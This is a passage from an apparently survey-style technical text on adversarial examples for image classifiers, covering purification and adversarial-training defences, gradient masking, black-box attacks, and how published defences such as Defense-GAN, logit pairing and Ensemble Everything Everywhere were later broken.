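PixelDefend goes through the image in the same order. It replaces each colour value with the most probable value under the PixelCNN, given the pixels already replaced, within 16 brightness levels of the original. An ordinary classifier then labels the purified image. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 levels, accuracy was 46% under the strongest attack tested, compared with 0% without the defence. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92% to 85%. Combined with a network trained on FGSM examples, the best version of PixelDefend reached 70% under attack.

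These attacks did not take the purification into account. Song and colleagues also tried one that did, by "unrolling" PixelDefend and back-propagating through the whole chain of network evaluations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and PixelDefend replaces them one after another. The chain rule multiplies the derivatives of successive steps. Over 200 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step shrinks the gradient to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size, and a factor of 1.1 makes it about 190 million times larger.

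In Song and colleagues' experiment, the attack took about ten hours for 100 images and returned them unchanged because the gradient vanished, as happens with FGSM on a distilled network. They cited this as evidence that adversarial examples for the whole system are hard to find. They also argued that, because the classifier and the PixelCNN had been trained separately, the PixelCNN is unlikely to assign a high probability to an image altered to fool the classifier.

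Athalye and colleagues avoided the long chain by using BPDA, with the identity function in place of the purification. At the same budget, accuracy fell to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to a network trained on PGD examples made it no more robust than that network alone. The attackers used a newer version of the PixelCNN, so they did not test exactly the original system, but the attack does not depend on the difference.

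### Defense-GAN and reparameterisation

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its generator G turns a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, into an image. Training pits the generator against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones. The defence searches for the code whose image is closest to the input:

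z* = the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖₂²

The classifier then labels G(z*) instead of x. This is a projection, because it moves the input to the nearest image that the generator can produce. If an adversarial change lies outside the generator's range, the projection removes it.

Finding z* exactly is too hard, so Defense-GAN takes 200 steps of gradient descent from each of ten random starting codes and keeps the best result:

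zₖ₊₁ = zₖ − η · ∇_z ‖G(zₖ) − x‖₂²

(The paper's appendix prints this with a plus sign, which would move the generated image away from the input.) To attack through this loop, one needs to know how the final code changes with x. Differentiating one step gives:

dzₖ₊₁/dx = (I − ηHₖ) · dzₖ/dx + 2η · G′(zₖ)ᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, Hₖ contains the second derivatives of the squared distance with respect to z, and G′ is the derivative of the generator. The matrix I − ηHₖ plays the same role as the factors 0.9 and 1.1 above. The last term brings in the image again at every step, so the gradient need not vanish completely. But the gradient can explode where the error surface curves downwards, and it doesn't show when a small change to the image will make a different starting code give the best match.

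Samangouei and colleagues expected this loop to protect the classifier even from an attacker who knew the whole system. On MNIST, one of their classifiers kept 98.8% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.3 and 98.9% under Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack, compared with 21.7% and 14.1% without the defence. Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed limit on distance, so the high accuracy against it shows that its search for adversarial examples failed.

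Athalye and colleagues first asked whether the generator's own range contains adversarial examples. They used reparameterisation, which searches over the latent code instead of the pixels:

1. Find a code z for which G(z) is as close as possible to the original image x.
2. Replace the unknown image x′ with G(z), so that every candidate is an image the generator can produce.
3. Change z by gradient descent to minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c · ℓ(G(z)), where ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong answer.
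4. Return x′ = G(z).

The gradient passes through the generator only once and never through the projection loop. The search succeeded on every image, at a mean L2 distance of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for the undefended classifier.

A perfect projector cannot remove a change that keeps the image within the generator's range. Suppose images have two pixels and the generator can produce only images in which both are equal. The original image is (0.5, 0.5), and the classifier errs when the average brightness exceeds 0.53. The altered image (0.6, 0.4) is outside the generator's range, and projection returns it to (0.5, 0.5). But (0.55, 0.55) is within the range, so a perfect projector leaves it unchanged and the classifier gets it wrong.

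The real Defense-GAN resists this attack because its projection is imperfect. Gradient descent from a random code may stop at (0.52, 0.52), which the classifier labels correctly. Similarly, Defense-GAN often moves an adversarial image to a different image in the generator's range, one the attacker has not prepared for. Athalye and colleagues therefore attacked the actual defence with BPDA, which left it with 55% accuracy, even with L2 changes of up to about 4.

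Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, later finished the job. They had independently studied nearly the same defence. In the 2019 version of their paper, they combined the search over latent codes with EOT:

maximise over z the average of ℓ′(G(z) + σu), with G(z) within the budget around x

Here u is a random direction of length 1, σ is a fixed distance, and ℓ′ is the logit margin in favour of a wrong class. The attack now searches for an image that the classifier gets wrong along with the images around it. In the two-pixel example, it would choose (0.6, 0.6) over (0.55, 0.55), because the imperfect projection could then have a larger error without restoring the right answer.

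This attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% with the settings and budget of Athalye and colleagues, and to 5% with the settings that Samangouei and colleagues had recommended. The imprecision that had stopped the earlier attack was therefore a form of noise, which the new attack overcame by averaging over similar noise. Jalal and colleagues also trained a classifier on pairs of similar generated images for which it gave very different outputs. They combined this with ordinary adversarial training and reported 96.26% accuracy on MNIST at an L2 budget of 1.5, compared with 91.88% for the best earlier method.

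### Purification with diffusion models

Newer defences replace the GAN with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images in many small steps. DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) adds random noise to an input to drown out any adversarial change, then removes the noise with the diffusion model. It combines both obstacles from the 2018 defences, since the noise is random and removing it takes dozens of steps.

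The amount of noise involves a trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean images. *ADBM* (2024) proposes a diffusion model built for purification. In one set of its tests, raising the number of noise-adding steps from 100 to 150 increased robust accuracy from 42.16% to 49.02% at an L∞ budget of 8/255. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92.38% to 87.89%, because the extra noise also hides details that the classifier needs.

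Back-propagating through the whole clean-up process normally takes too much memory, because it requires storing the intermediate results of every step. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which treats the process as a differential equation and computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, with little storage. They combined this with EOT to handle the random noise.

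*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this evaluation, because the gradient is only as accurate as the numerical solver used to compute it and nobody had properly compared attacks that use the full gradient. Its attack differentiates a surrogate for the clean-up process. *DiffAttack* (2023) splits the process into segments to save memory and adds a loss term for the intermediate images, so that the gradient does not have to pass through the whole process. It reports that AutoAttack fails on these defences because of unstable gradients, memory limits and randomness.

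Other researchers used gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest during back-propagation. This takes longer but gives the exact gradient of the real process. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) combines these gradients with EOT and PGD. *ADBM* concluded that even the improved attacks had not tested DiffPure adequately. It said the attack using the surrogate was inadequate because it did not compute the full gradient.

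In 2025 Kassis and colleagues went further with DiffBreak, a study and toolkit. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of robustness testing, reports that they found earlier evaluations had computed incorrect gradients through the diffusion process and had sampled too little of its randomness. When both errors were corrected, the robustness of diffusion purification collapsed. Talluri adds that a separate evaluation framework, DiffHammer, confirmed the finding. If so, robust accuracies measured with the older attacks are a poor guide to how these defences would perform against a competent attacker.

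The number of runs matters because a random defence can classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Suppose purification fails on 30% of runs for an adversarial image. A test that runs the defence once will usually record a correct answer, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 97% chance of at least one success. Athalye and colleagues set a much stricter standard for the attacker, requiring the defence to fail on all ten runs.

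A defender can purify each input several times and take a majority vote, which would usually correct an image that fails on 30% of runs. The attacker must then find a change that works on more than half of the runs. Talluri reports that Kassis and colleagues defeated this version too, and recommends at least 50 random draws in future evaluations. Kassis and colleagues' study covered only images, so diffusion purification for sound and text has not been tested in this way.

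## Multi-step adversarial training

A network trained on single-step examples can learn to weaken those examples without becoming robust. In June 2017 Mądry and colleagues instead trained networks on PGD examples, which are much harder to weaken. Theirs was one of the two defences from ICLR 2018 that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not break.

### The min-max objective

The objective of PGD training, which single-step methods approximate, is to find the weights θ that minimise the average loss at the worst change δ within the budget. Finding the worst change is the inner problem, the attacker's, and choosing the weights is the outer problem, the defender's. If the average loss is close to zero, almost no allowed change fools the network, whatever method the attacker uses. Objectives of this kind go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1939. Three groups applied them to adversarial examples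 in 2015, but Mądry and colleagues note that all three relied mainly on a single linear step to solve the inner problem.

For each batch of images, training runs several steps of PGD from a random point within the budget and then updates the weights on the resulting images. As in single-step training, the update treats each δ as fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this when δ* is the only change that maximizes the loss, because the derivative of the maximum loss with respect to the weights then equals the derivative of the loss at δ*.

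For example, suppose a model has one weight θ and its loss is (θ − δ)², where the attack can choose any change δ between −1 and 1. At θ = 0.5 the worst change is δ = −1, where the loss is 2.25 and its derivative with respect to θ is 3. Training on this change lowers θ, which reduces the worst-case loss. But δ = 1 is also a local maximum, with a loss of 0.25 and a derivative of −1. If the attack stopped there, training would raise θ and increase the worst-case loss. PGD reaches δ = −1 from three-quarters of the possible starting points.

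The theorem's conditions hold only roughly for real networks, because rectified linear units have a kink and PGD may stop at a local maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue that an update still lowers the loss on the adversarial example PGD found. In the one-weight model, however, such an update can raise the loss on another example, so the method depends on how close PGD's maxima come to the highest possible loss.

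### What 100,000 restarts found

To test this, Mądry and colleagues took five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended in many different places, about as far apart as random points within the budget. The loss dipped between these places, so they were separate maxima. Yet for any one image the final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers.

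Madry et al. concluded that PGD finds roughly the highest loss that any attack using only gradients can find. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD is therefore robust to all such "first-order" attacks, and compared this to cryptography, which considers only attackers with limited computing power. They acknowledged that random starts could miss an isolated maximum with a much higher loss. The test also used only ten images, a small sample, and its result describes only the networks they tested.

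### The size of the network

A robust classifier has to give the right label throughout the region around each image, which requires a more complicated class boundary. Mądry and colleagues found that very small MNIST networks could learn from ordinary images, but gave every image the same label when trained on PGD examples.

On CIFAR-10 they compared a residual network with a version ten times as wide. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255:

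| Training images | Narrow, clean | Narrow, PGD | Wide, clean | Wide, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 87.4% | 0.0% | 90.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 79.4% | 43.7% | 87.3% | 45.8% |

With PGD training, the extra width added 8 points of clean accuracy but only 2 points of robust accuracy. The wide network classified 100% of the training images correctly under PGD, so it was large enough and the optimisation had worked, but it was less robust on new images.

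### Results and public challenges

The table shows the accuracy of the main MNIST network at ε = 0.3 and the wide CIFAR-10 network at 8/255:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, one run (40 steps on MNIST, 20 on CIFAR-10) | 93.2% | 45.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps and 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |
| PGD with Carlini and Wagner's logit margin | 94.0% | 46.8% |
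| PGD examples from a separately trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

Restarts mattered more on MNIST than the nearly equal losses would suggest. With 40 steps, increasing the number of runs from one to 20 lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. For some images, the maximum loss is probably close to the value at which the label changes, so small differences between runs determine whether it changes.

The researchers then invited anyone to attack their networks. *mnist challenge* (2017) published the code and architecture but kept the weights secret until October 2017. The best black-box entry, which used a generative network to produce adversarial examples, reduced accuracy to 92.76%. After releasing the weights, the organisers opened a white-box leaderboard with their own PGD attack, which reduced accuracy to 89.62% with 50 restarts. The best entry, from August 2021, reduced it to 88.00%. Square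 Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, reduced it to 88.25%, only slightly lower than the organisers' PGD did. If the network had been masking its gradients, accuracy would usually have fallen much further under a gradient-free attack.

In the companion *cifar10 challenge* (2017), no black-box entry beat the organisers' own transfer attack, which reduced the model's accuracy to 63.39%. By August 2018 the best white-box attack had reduced it to 44.71%, compared with 47.04% for 20 steps of PGD.

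### The verdict of Athalye and colleagues

Athalye and colleagues judged that PGD training does not obfuscate gradients, because ordinary optimisation attacks find adversarial examples for these networks at about the rate the defenders reported. The defenders' evaluation also included every check for obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommend. The attacks Athalye and colleagues ran left 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, slightly more than the 45.8% in the defenders' paper.

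The other defence whose claims held up was cascade adversarial training. It makes iterative adversarial examples on one network and adds them to the training set of a second network, which otherwise trains on single-step examples that take less computation to make. A penalty keeps the second network's outputs for clean and adversarial images close together. Athalye and colleagues list its accuracy as 15% at a budget of 0.015 (their text says 16%), while PGD training keeps over 70% at that budget. The defence's claims held up because they were modest, and the defenders had already run Carlini and Wagner's attack and reported the results.

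### Cost and lost accuracy

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training with k steps takes k + 1 times as long as ordinary training. With 7 steps, the CIFAR-10 network takes 8 times as long to train, and with 40 steps, the MNIST network takes 41 times as long. Adversarial training also lowered the wide CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

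Athalye and colleagues also pointed out that earlier researchers had struggled to make adversarial training work on ImageNet, and that training only on L∞ examples gives limited robustness under other norms.

### Masked gradients under other norms

Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network also resisted L2 attacks, with good accuracy under PGD even at a distance of 4.5. The apparent L2 resistance turned out to be gradient masking. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) concluded that even MNIST was far from solved. They and later researchers found that Mądry's network was weak in other norms against decision-based attacks, which use only the label the network returns.

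The cause is visible in the network's first layer. It uses only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of these has a single nonzero weight. With the rectified linear unit that follows, such a filter computes:

max(αx − β, 0)

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.5. A black background pixel has the value 0, and an L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise it only to 0.3, so the filter's output stays at zero and the robustness is real. An L2 attacker with a budget of 2, however, can turn four black pixels fully white, and all four then pass the threshold. The filter's slope at 0 is zero, so it masks the gradient that would reveal this L2 attack.

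Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that the loss rises in sharp steps, as this account predicts. Gradient-free attacks succeeded where gradient-based attacks had failed. Under L2 PGD, the L∞-trained network scored higher than a network trained on L2 examples, so a comparison based on PGD alone would rank the two networks in the wrong order.

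Training on several norms at once does not reliably prevent gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) reports that two simple ways of combining the norms often produced masked gradients on MNIST. Networks with thresholding filters tended to be more vulnerable to decision-based L1 and L2 attacks.

Mądry and colleagues tried building thresholds and similar features into a network by hand, without adversarial training. A simple PGD attack fooled this network on every test image, so thresholds alone do not explain the robustness to L∞ attacks.

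Newer models are still weak against other kinds of attack. Talluri tested leading CIFAR-10 models under several norms and reported a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow applied PGD training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (March 2018). Training took about six days on 53 machines with one graphics processor each. PGD training alone, on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, gave only 3.9% accuracy under targeted attacks with a budget of 16/255.

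Their new method, adversarial logit pairing, adds a term to the loss:

J + λ · average of ‖Z(x) − Z(x′)‖₂²

Here J is the usual adversarial training loss, Z gives the logits, x′ is the adversarial version of x, and λ sets the weight of the new term. If x is a picture of a cat, ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to label both x and x′ as cats. Kannan and colleagues also wanted the network to learn that x′ resembles that particular picture. They hoped this would make it rely on meaningful features.

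Reported accuracy rose to 27.9%, from 1.5% for the best earlier method in their comparison. They also used the new network to attack ensemble adversarial training, and transferred examples lowered that defence's accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1%. They cautioned that they had no proof of robustness and that new attacks might succeed.

A network can reduce the added term without moving the class boundary. Suppose a two-class network gives logits of (8, 2) for a clean image and (3, 2) for its adversarial version. The squared distance between them is 25. Dividing all the network's logits by 10 reduces this to 0.25 but changes none of the predicted labels. The cross-entropy part of the loss discourages this shrinking but may not prevent it.

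### A longer attack on logit pairing

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye tested an ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018). Kannan and colleagues had used at most 10 attack steps. Raising the number of steps in the released test code from 20 to 100 reduced accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, at the original perturbation limit of 16/255, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label 98.6% of the time.

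Engstrom and colleagues also objected to the threat model, because Kannan and colleagues had tested only targeted attacks, citing Athalye and colleagues' advice for ImageNet. That advice was meant for attackers. Forcing a particular label is harder than causing any misclassification, so resisting only targeted attacks is weaker evidence of a defence's robustness. Untargeted attacks reduced the network's accuracy to 0.1%.

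Kannan and colleagues had made the same choice in training, using examples that lower the loss for a wrong class, whereas the min-max objective requires examples that raise the loss for the correct one. They also trained partly on clean images. Engstrom and colleagues described both as departures from the min-max objective but did not test how much each contributed to the failure.

To see why short attacks had failed, researchers plotted the loss around test images along two directions, the sign of the gradient and a random vector of plus and minus ones. Around some images, the loss surface was bumpier than for an ordinary network, and the loss was lower close to the image. PGD needed more steps around these images but still found an adversarial example.

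Kannan and colleagues accepted the result but replied that their published figures came from different models, which they had not released. Outsiders therefore could not test the models behind the 27.9% figure.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested a wider range of networks in October. They included two cheap variants from the original paper that need no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing brings the logits of random pairs of ordinary images together, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. The table shows accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where "PGD training" means training on half clean and half adversarial images:

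| Network | PGD, 40 small steps | PGD, 200 larger steps | The same with 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| PGD training | 95.6% | 93.1% | 88.2% |
| PGD training with adversarial logit pairing | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% |

The variants that used less computation had distorted the loss surface and added almost no robustness. On some images, only a few of the 10,000 restarts found an adversarial example. The nearly equal losses observed in 2017 are therefore specific to particular networks, and an evaluator cannot assume that a new defence will produce them.

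Adversarial logit pairing may help a little. It added 1.7 points in the table, but it lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 85.7% when all the training images were adversarial. Both differences are small for a test on 1,000 images. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, the accuracy of a network released by Kannan and colleagues fell from 31.8% to 3.6% under the stronger attack. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining gains were real or due to the distorted loss surface.

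### TRADES

TRADES, a widely used method by Zhang and others, also compares a network's outputs for the clean and the altered image, but it compares probabilities instead of logits:

J(x, y) + β · max KL(F(x), F(x′)), where the maximum is over all x′ within the budget

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. The first term rewards accuracy on clean images, the second rewards stable outputs, and β sets the balance between them. The divergence is smallest at x′ = x, where its gradient is zero, so the attack used in training has to start from a slightly altered image.

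Talluri reports that Li and others showed at ICLR 2025 that TRADES can also mask gradients. The masking depends on the batch size, β and the learning rate, and adding Gaussian noise to the training images can help. A network trained with TRADES may therefore only appear robust, and a paper may mention these settings only in an appendix.

### Certified defences

A failed attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but a certified defence computes a lower bound that holds against any attack within the perturbation budget. For the earlier classifier with weights (2, −1, 3, −2) and a score of 0.3, a change of at most ε per input lowers the score by at most 8ε. At ε = 0.03 the score stays at least 0.06, which proves that no adversarial example exists within the budget. At ε = 0.1 the bound is −0.5, so it gives no proof. In a deep network the bounds usually become looser with each layer,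 so the method can fail to certify images that are safe. Researchers therefore train networks to be easy to certify, which restricts what the networks can learn. In 2018, according to Kannan and colleagues, the guaranteed robustness was small compared with what PGD training achieved in tests, and Mosbach and colleagues noted that the methods did not yet scale to ImageNet. The proof also depends on correct software, and Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

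### Robust accuracy since 2018

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best robust accuracy has risen from 47% in 2018 to above 70%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists 59.53% for a model from 2019. It tests models with AutoAttack and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. Its main rules exclude randomised defences and those with an optimisation loop, because these features often hinder gradient attacks without adding much robustness.

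In *Initial Query*, Carlini reproduces the leaderboard as it stood in 2024. The top model had 71.07% robust accuracy and 93.27% clean accuracy, so it also recovered most of the clean accuracy lost to PGD training in 2017. Its makers trained it on an additional 50 million synthetic images. More data could plausibly help, because PGD training had reached 100% robust accuracy on its training images but only 46% on new ones. In 2026, the strongest network Wang started from had 74.1% robust accuracy on a quarter of the test images, before Wang added the prototype module.

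## Tests for masked gradients and the evaluation of defences since 2018

Measured robust accuracy depends on the attacks used, so evaluators need a way to tell when a better attack might exist, even if no one has built it yet. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masked gradients.

### Five warning signs

Each sign is a result that should not occur if the attack is working properly:

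- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. An iterative attack can take the same first step and then improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a local optimum.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones. A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows and could run the same attack. One of Papernot and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST networks showed this sign.
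- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images. Such an attacker could swap the picture for one of another class, so accuracy should fall to zero. The ballot classifier that kept 100% accuracy at a budget of 255 brightness levels shows this sign.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. Random noise is a very inefficient attack, so a search with a useful gradient should beat it.
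- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful. Every image within the smaller budget is also within the larger one.

The comparisons are fair only if the two attacks have the same goal and limits. For instance, FGSM succeeded against random resizing and padding where DeepFool failed, but this is weak evidence about the gradients because only FGSM used its whole perturbation budget. Athalye and colleagues also warned that the signs may not cover every case of masking.

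### Attacks that need no gradient

To compare white-box and black-box attacks, an evaluator needs a good black-box attack. Attacks that use a substitute model depend on adversarial examples transferring to the defended model, which does not always happen. Other attacks query the defended model and use its outputs to choose how to change the input.

The most direct way is to estimate the gradient by finite differences. The attacker brightens one pixel by a small amount h, darkens it by the same amount, and compares the attack objective f at the two points:

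∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ is 1 at pixel i and 0 elsewhere. A full gradient takes two queries per colour value, which is 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image and more than 536,000 for an ImageNet image of 299 by 299 pixels. ZOO, an attack that Chen and others published in 2017, needs fewer queries per step because it updates only a few randomly chosen pixels at a time. It optimises Carlini and Wagner's objective using the logarithms of the model's probabilities. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits, so the attacker can compute the logit margin without seeing the logits, unless a probability has rounded to zero.

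Finite differences can also miss the jumps in a step function. In the earlier one-pixel example, the defence rounds brightness to eight levels and the pixel has the value 0.32. With h = 0.0001, both test values round to 0.286, so the estimated slope is zero, as is the true slope. With h = 0.1, the test values are 0.42 and 0.22, which round to 0.429 and 0.286, so the estimate reflects the network's slope. Masking can therefore still affect an attack that avoids back-propagation, and the attacker has to choose an h large enough to cross the defence's steps.

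Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA, changes all pixels at once. Each draw picks a vector v whose entries are randomly 1 or −1, and the estimate is:

ĝ = average over the draws of v · (f(x + h·v) − f(x − h·v)) / 2h

For a linear function with gradient g, the fraction equals Σⱼ gⱼvⱼ. Multiplying it by vᵢ gives gᵢ plus terms of the form gⱼvⱼvᵢ, which are positive as often as negative and average out to zero. The earlier classifier with weights (2, −1, 3, −2) shows this for the score w·x:

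| Draw v | Fraction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | (2, 2, 2, 2) |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 8 | (8, −8, 8, −8) |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | −2 | (−2, 2, 2, −2) |
| Average | | (2, −1, 3, −2) |

These four draws happen to give the exact gradient. Random draws give a noisy estimate, and the noise grows with the number of pixels. A real attack therefore averages hundreds of draws per step, then updates the image as PGD would.

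Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, adapted SPSA into an attack that reduced the accuracy of several recent defences to near zero. These included PixelDefend and the denoiser that won the defence track of the NIPS 2017 competition. Unlike BPDA, SPSA does not require the attacker to find a differentiable approximation of the defence's steps.

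The boundary attack, from Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, uses only the label. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves towards the original:

1. Take a small random step that keeps the distance to the original about the same.
2. Take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the new image if the model still misclassifies it, and otherwise discard it.

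Repeating this many thousands of times moves the image along the class boundary to a point close to the original. The attack works on distilled networks because enlarging the logits does not change any label, but it needs many queries. An attacker who stops early gets an image further from the original than necessary, and an evaluator may mistake the extra distance for robustness.

### A staircase that misled a robustness score

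Another way to avoid weak attacks is to measure robustness without attacking. CLEVER, a score that Weng and others proposed in 2018, was meant to estimate a lower limit on the distance from an image to the nearest adversarial example, whereas an attack can only give an upper limit. The method samples random points around the image, measures the gradient at each, and estimates the steepest slope in the neighbourhood. If the correct class leads by 2 and the slope of that lead never exceeds 4, no change smaller than 0.5 can alter the label.

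Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that a masked gradient misleads the score in the same way as it misleads an attack. Take any vulnerable network g and put a staircase in front of it:

f(x) = g(h(x)), with h(x) = ceil(c·x) / c

With c = 255, this rounds each pixel up to a standard brightness level and hardly affects the network's outputs. But the gradient of f is zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER finds a slope of zero at every point it samples and rates f as extremely robust, as if f were constant.

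CLEVER's theory covers only Lipschitz-continuous functions, whose slope stays within a finite limit, so it excludes a staircase function, which has jumps. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The new function satisfies the theory, but if the ramps are narrow enough, a random sample almost never lands on one. A thousand random samples of a 784-pixel image contain 784,000 pixel values. If the ramps take up a billionth of each step, the chance that any of these values lies on a ramp is less than one in a thousand.

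Goodfellow adds that on a digital computer every function that is not constant changes in jumps, so no real network strictly meets the theory's condition. The gradient of a saturated sigmoid can also be rounded to zero unintentionally, and the score does not show when this has happened. CLEVER's developers later combined it with BPDA, which handles a known staircase function, but the user must first suspect that there is one.

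### Two defences in 2018 and thirteen in 2020

In April 2018, Athalye and Carlini tested the two white-box defences at that year's CVPR, a computer vision conference, and reduced both to 0% accuracy with existing techniques. One defence, pixel deflection, replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. They broke it using BPDA with the identity function. The other defence, the denoiser from the NIPS 2017 competition, is an ordinary differentiable network, so they ran PGD on the denoiser and the classifier together. Attackers in the competition could not see the defence, so its high score there did not measure its robustness to attackers who could.

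Defenders increasingly designed their own adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. The defenders had tried to attack their own work adaptively, but all thirteen defences failed against better attacks. Tramèr and his colleagues chose instructive cases rather than a random sample, so the result does not show how many defences fail in general.

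One of the thirteen was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to the image can change which activations are kept, so the network's output jumps and a gradient computed at one point poorly predicts how the output changes nearby. Another, ME-Net, reconstructs the image from a random selection of its pixels. Its gradients looked meaningful to people, but an adaptive attack left it with little robustness.

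The main lesson was how to choose attacks. The 2018 breaks had introduced general tools such as BPDA, while the 2020 attackers mostly combined known tools, chosen according to what made each defence's evaluation fail. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis has shown to be ineffective.

### AutoAttack

Adaptive attacks take expert time, and a defender has little incentive to make them strong. In 2020 Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test that works without tuning. It runs four attacks on every image and counts the image as robust only if all four fail:

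- APGD with cross-entropy is a form of PGD that starts with large steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.
- APGD with the DLR loss does the same with an objective that the scale of the logits cannot affect.
- FAB looks for the closest adversarial example instead of the highest loss. It approximates the class boundary by a plane, moves to it, and pulls the image back towards the original.
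- Square Attack uses no gradient. It recolours a random square patch of the image and keeps the change if it brings the model closer to an error. The squares shrink as the search goes on.

The four attacks in AutoAttack are meant to fail in different ways. A saturated softmax can stop the cross-entropy attack but not the DLR attack, and a vanishing gradient can stop the three attacks that use gradients but not Square Attack. Talluri reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 models and found lower robust accuracy than published in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

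However, AutoAttack is not tailored to the defence it is testing. Talluri also cites a study of "imbalanced gradients", in which one term of the attack's loss has a much larger gradient than the other and steers the search in a poor direction. An attack that first treats the terms separately beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. AutoAttack can therefore expose weak evaluations, but using it does not guarantee that an evaluation is strong.

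### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In 2024 Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. They claimed robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, without adversarial training. The defence makes several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and feeds them all to one network. Separate classifiers make predictions from the network's intermediate layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. CrossMax shifts the scores so that no layer or class dominates, then takes each class's third-highest score across the layers.

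The defence had passed AutoAttack, and there also seemed to be good evidence that it did not mask gradients. An unlimited attack that started from a blank image and aimed for "cat" produced an image with cat-like features. The attack could evidently optimise through the defence, and robust models often have meaningful gradients of this kind.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that two existing tests would have revealed the problem. The first is to plot the loss around an image. The plot had many sharp spikes, but most disappeared when the researchers held the random choices fixed, so the randomness was hiding the gradient.

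The second test, by Zimmermann and others, checks the attack on a problem with a known solution. The evaluator replaces the network's last layer with one trained so that every test image has an adversarial example nearby, then runs the attack from the original evaluation. A sound attack should always find an adversarial example, but this attack did so only 60% of the time. In an ordinary evaluation, a failed attack may mean there was nothing to find, and this test rules that out. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the original last layer may be harder to attack than the new one.

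Zhang and colleagues then trained the defence with the released code and added one technique at a time. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 images, averaged over ten runs:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
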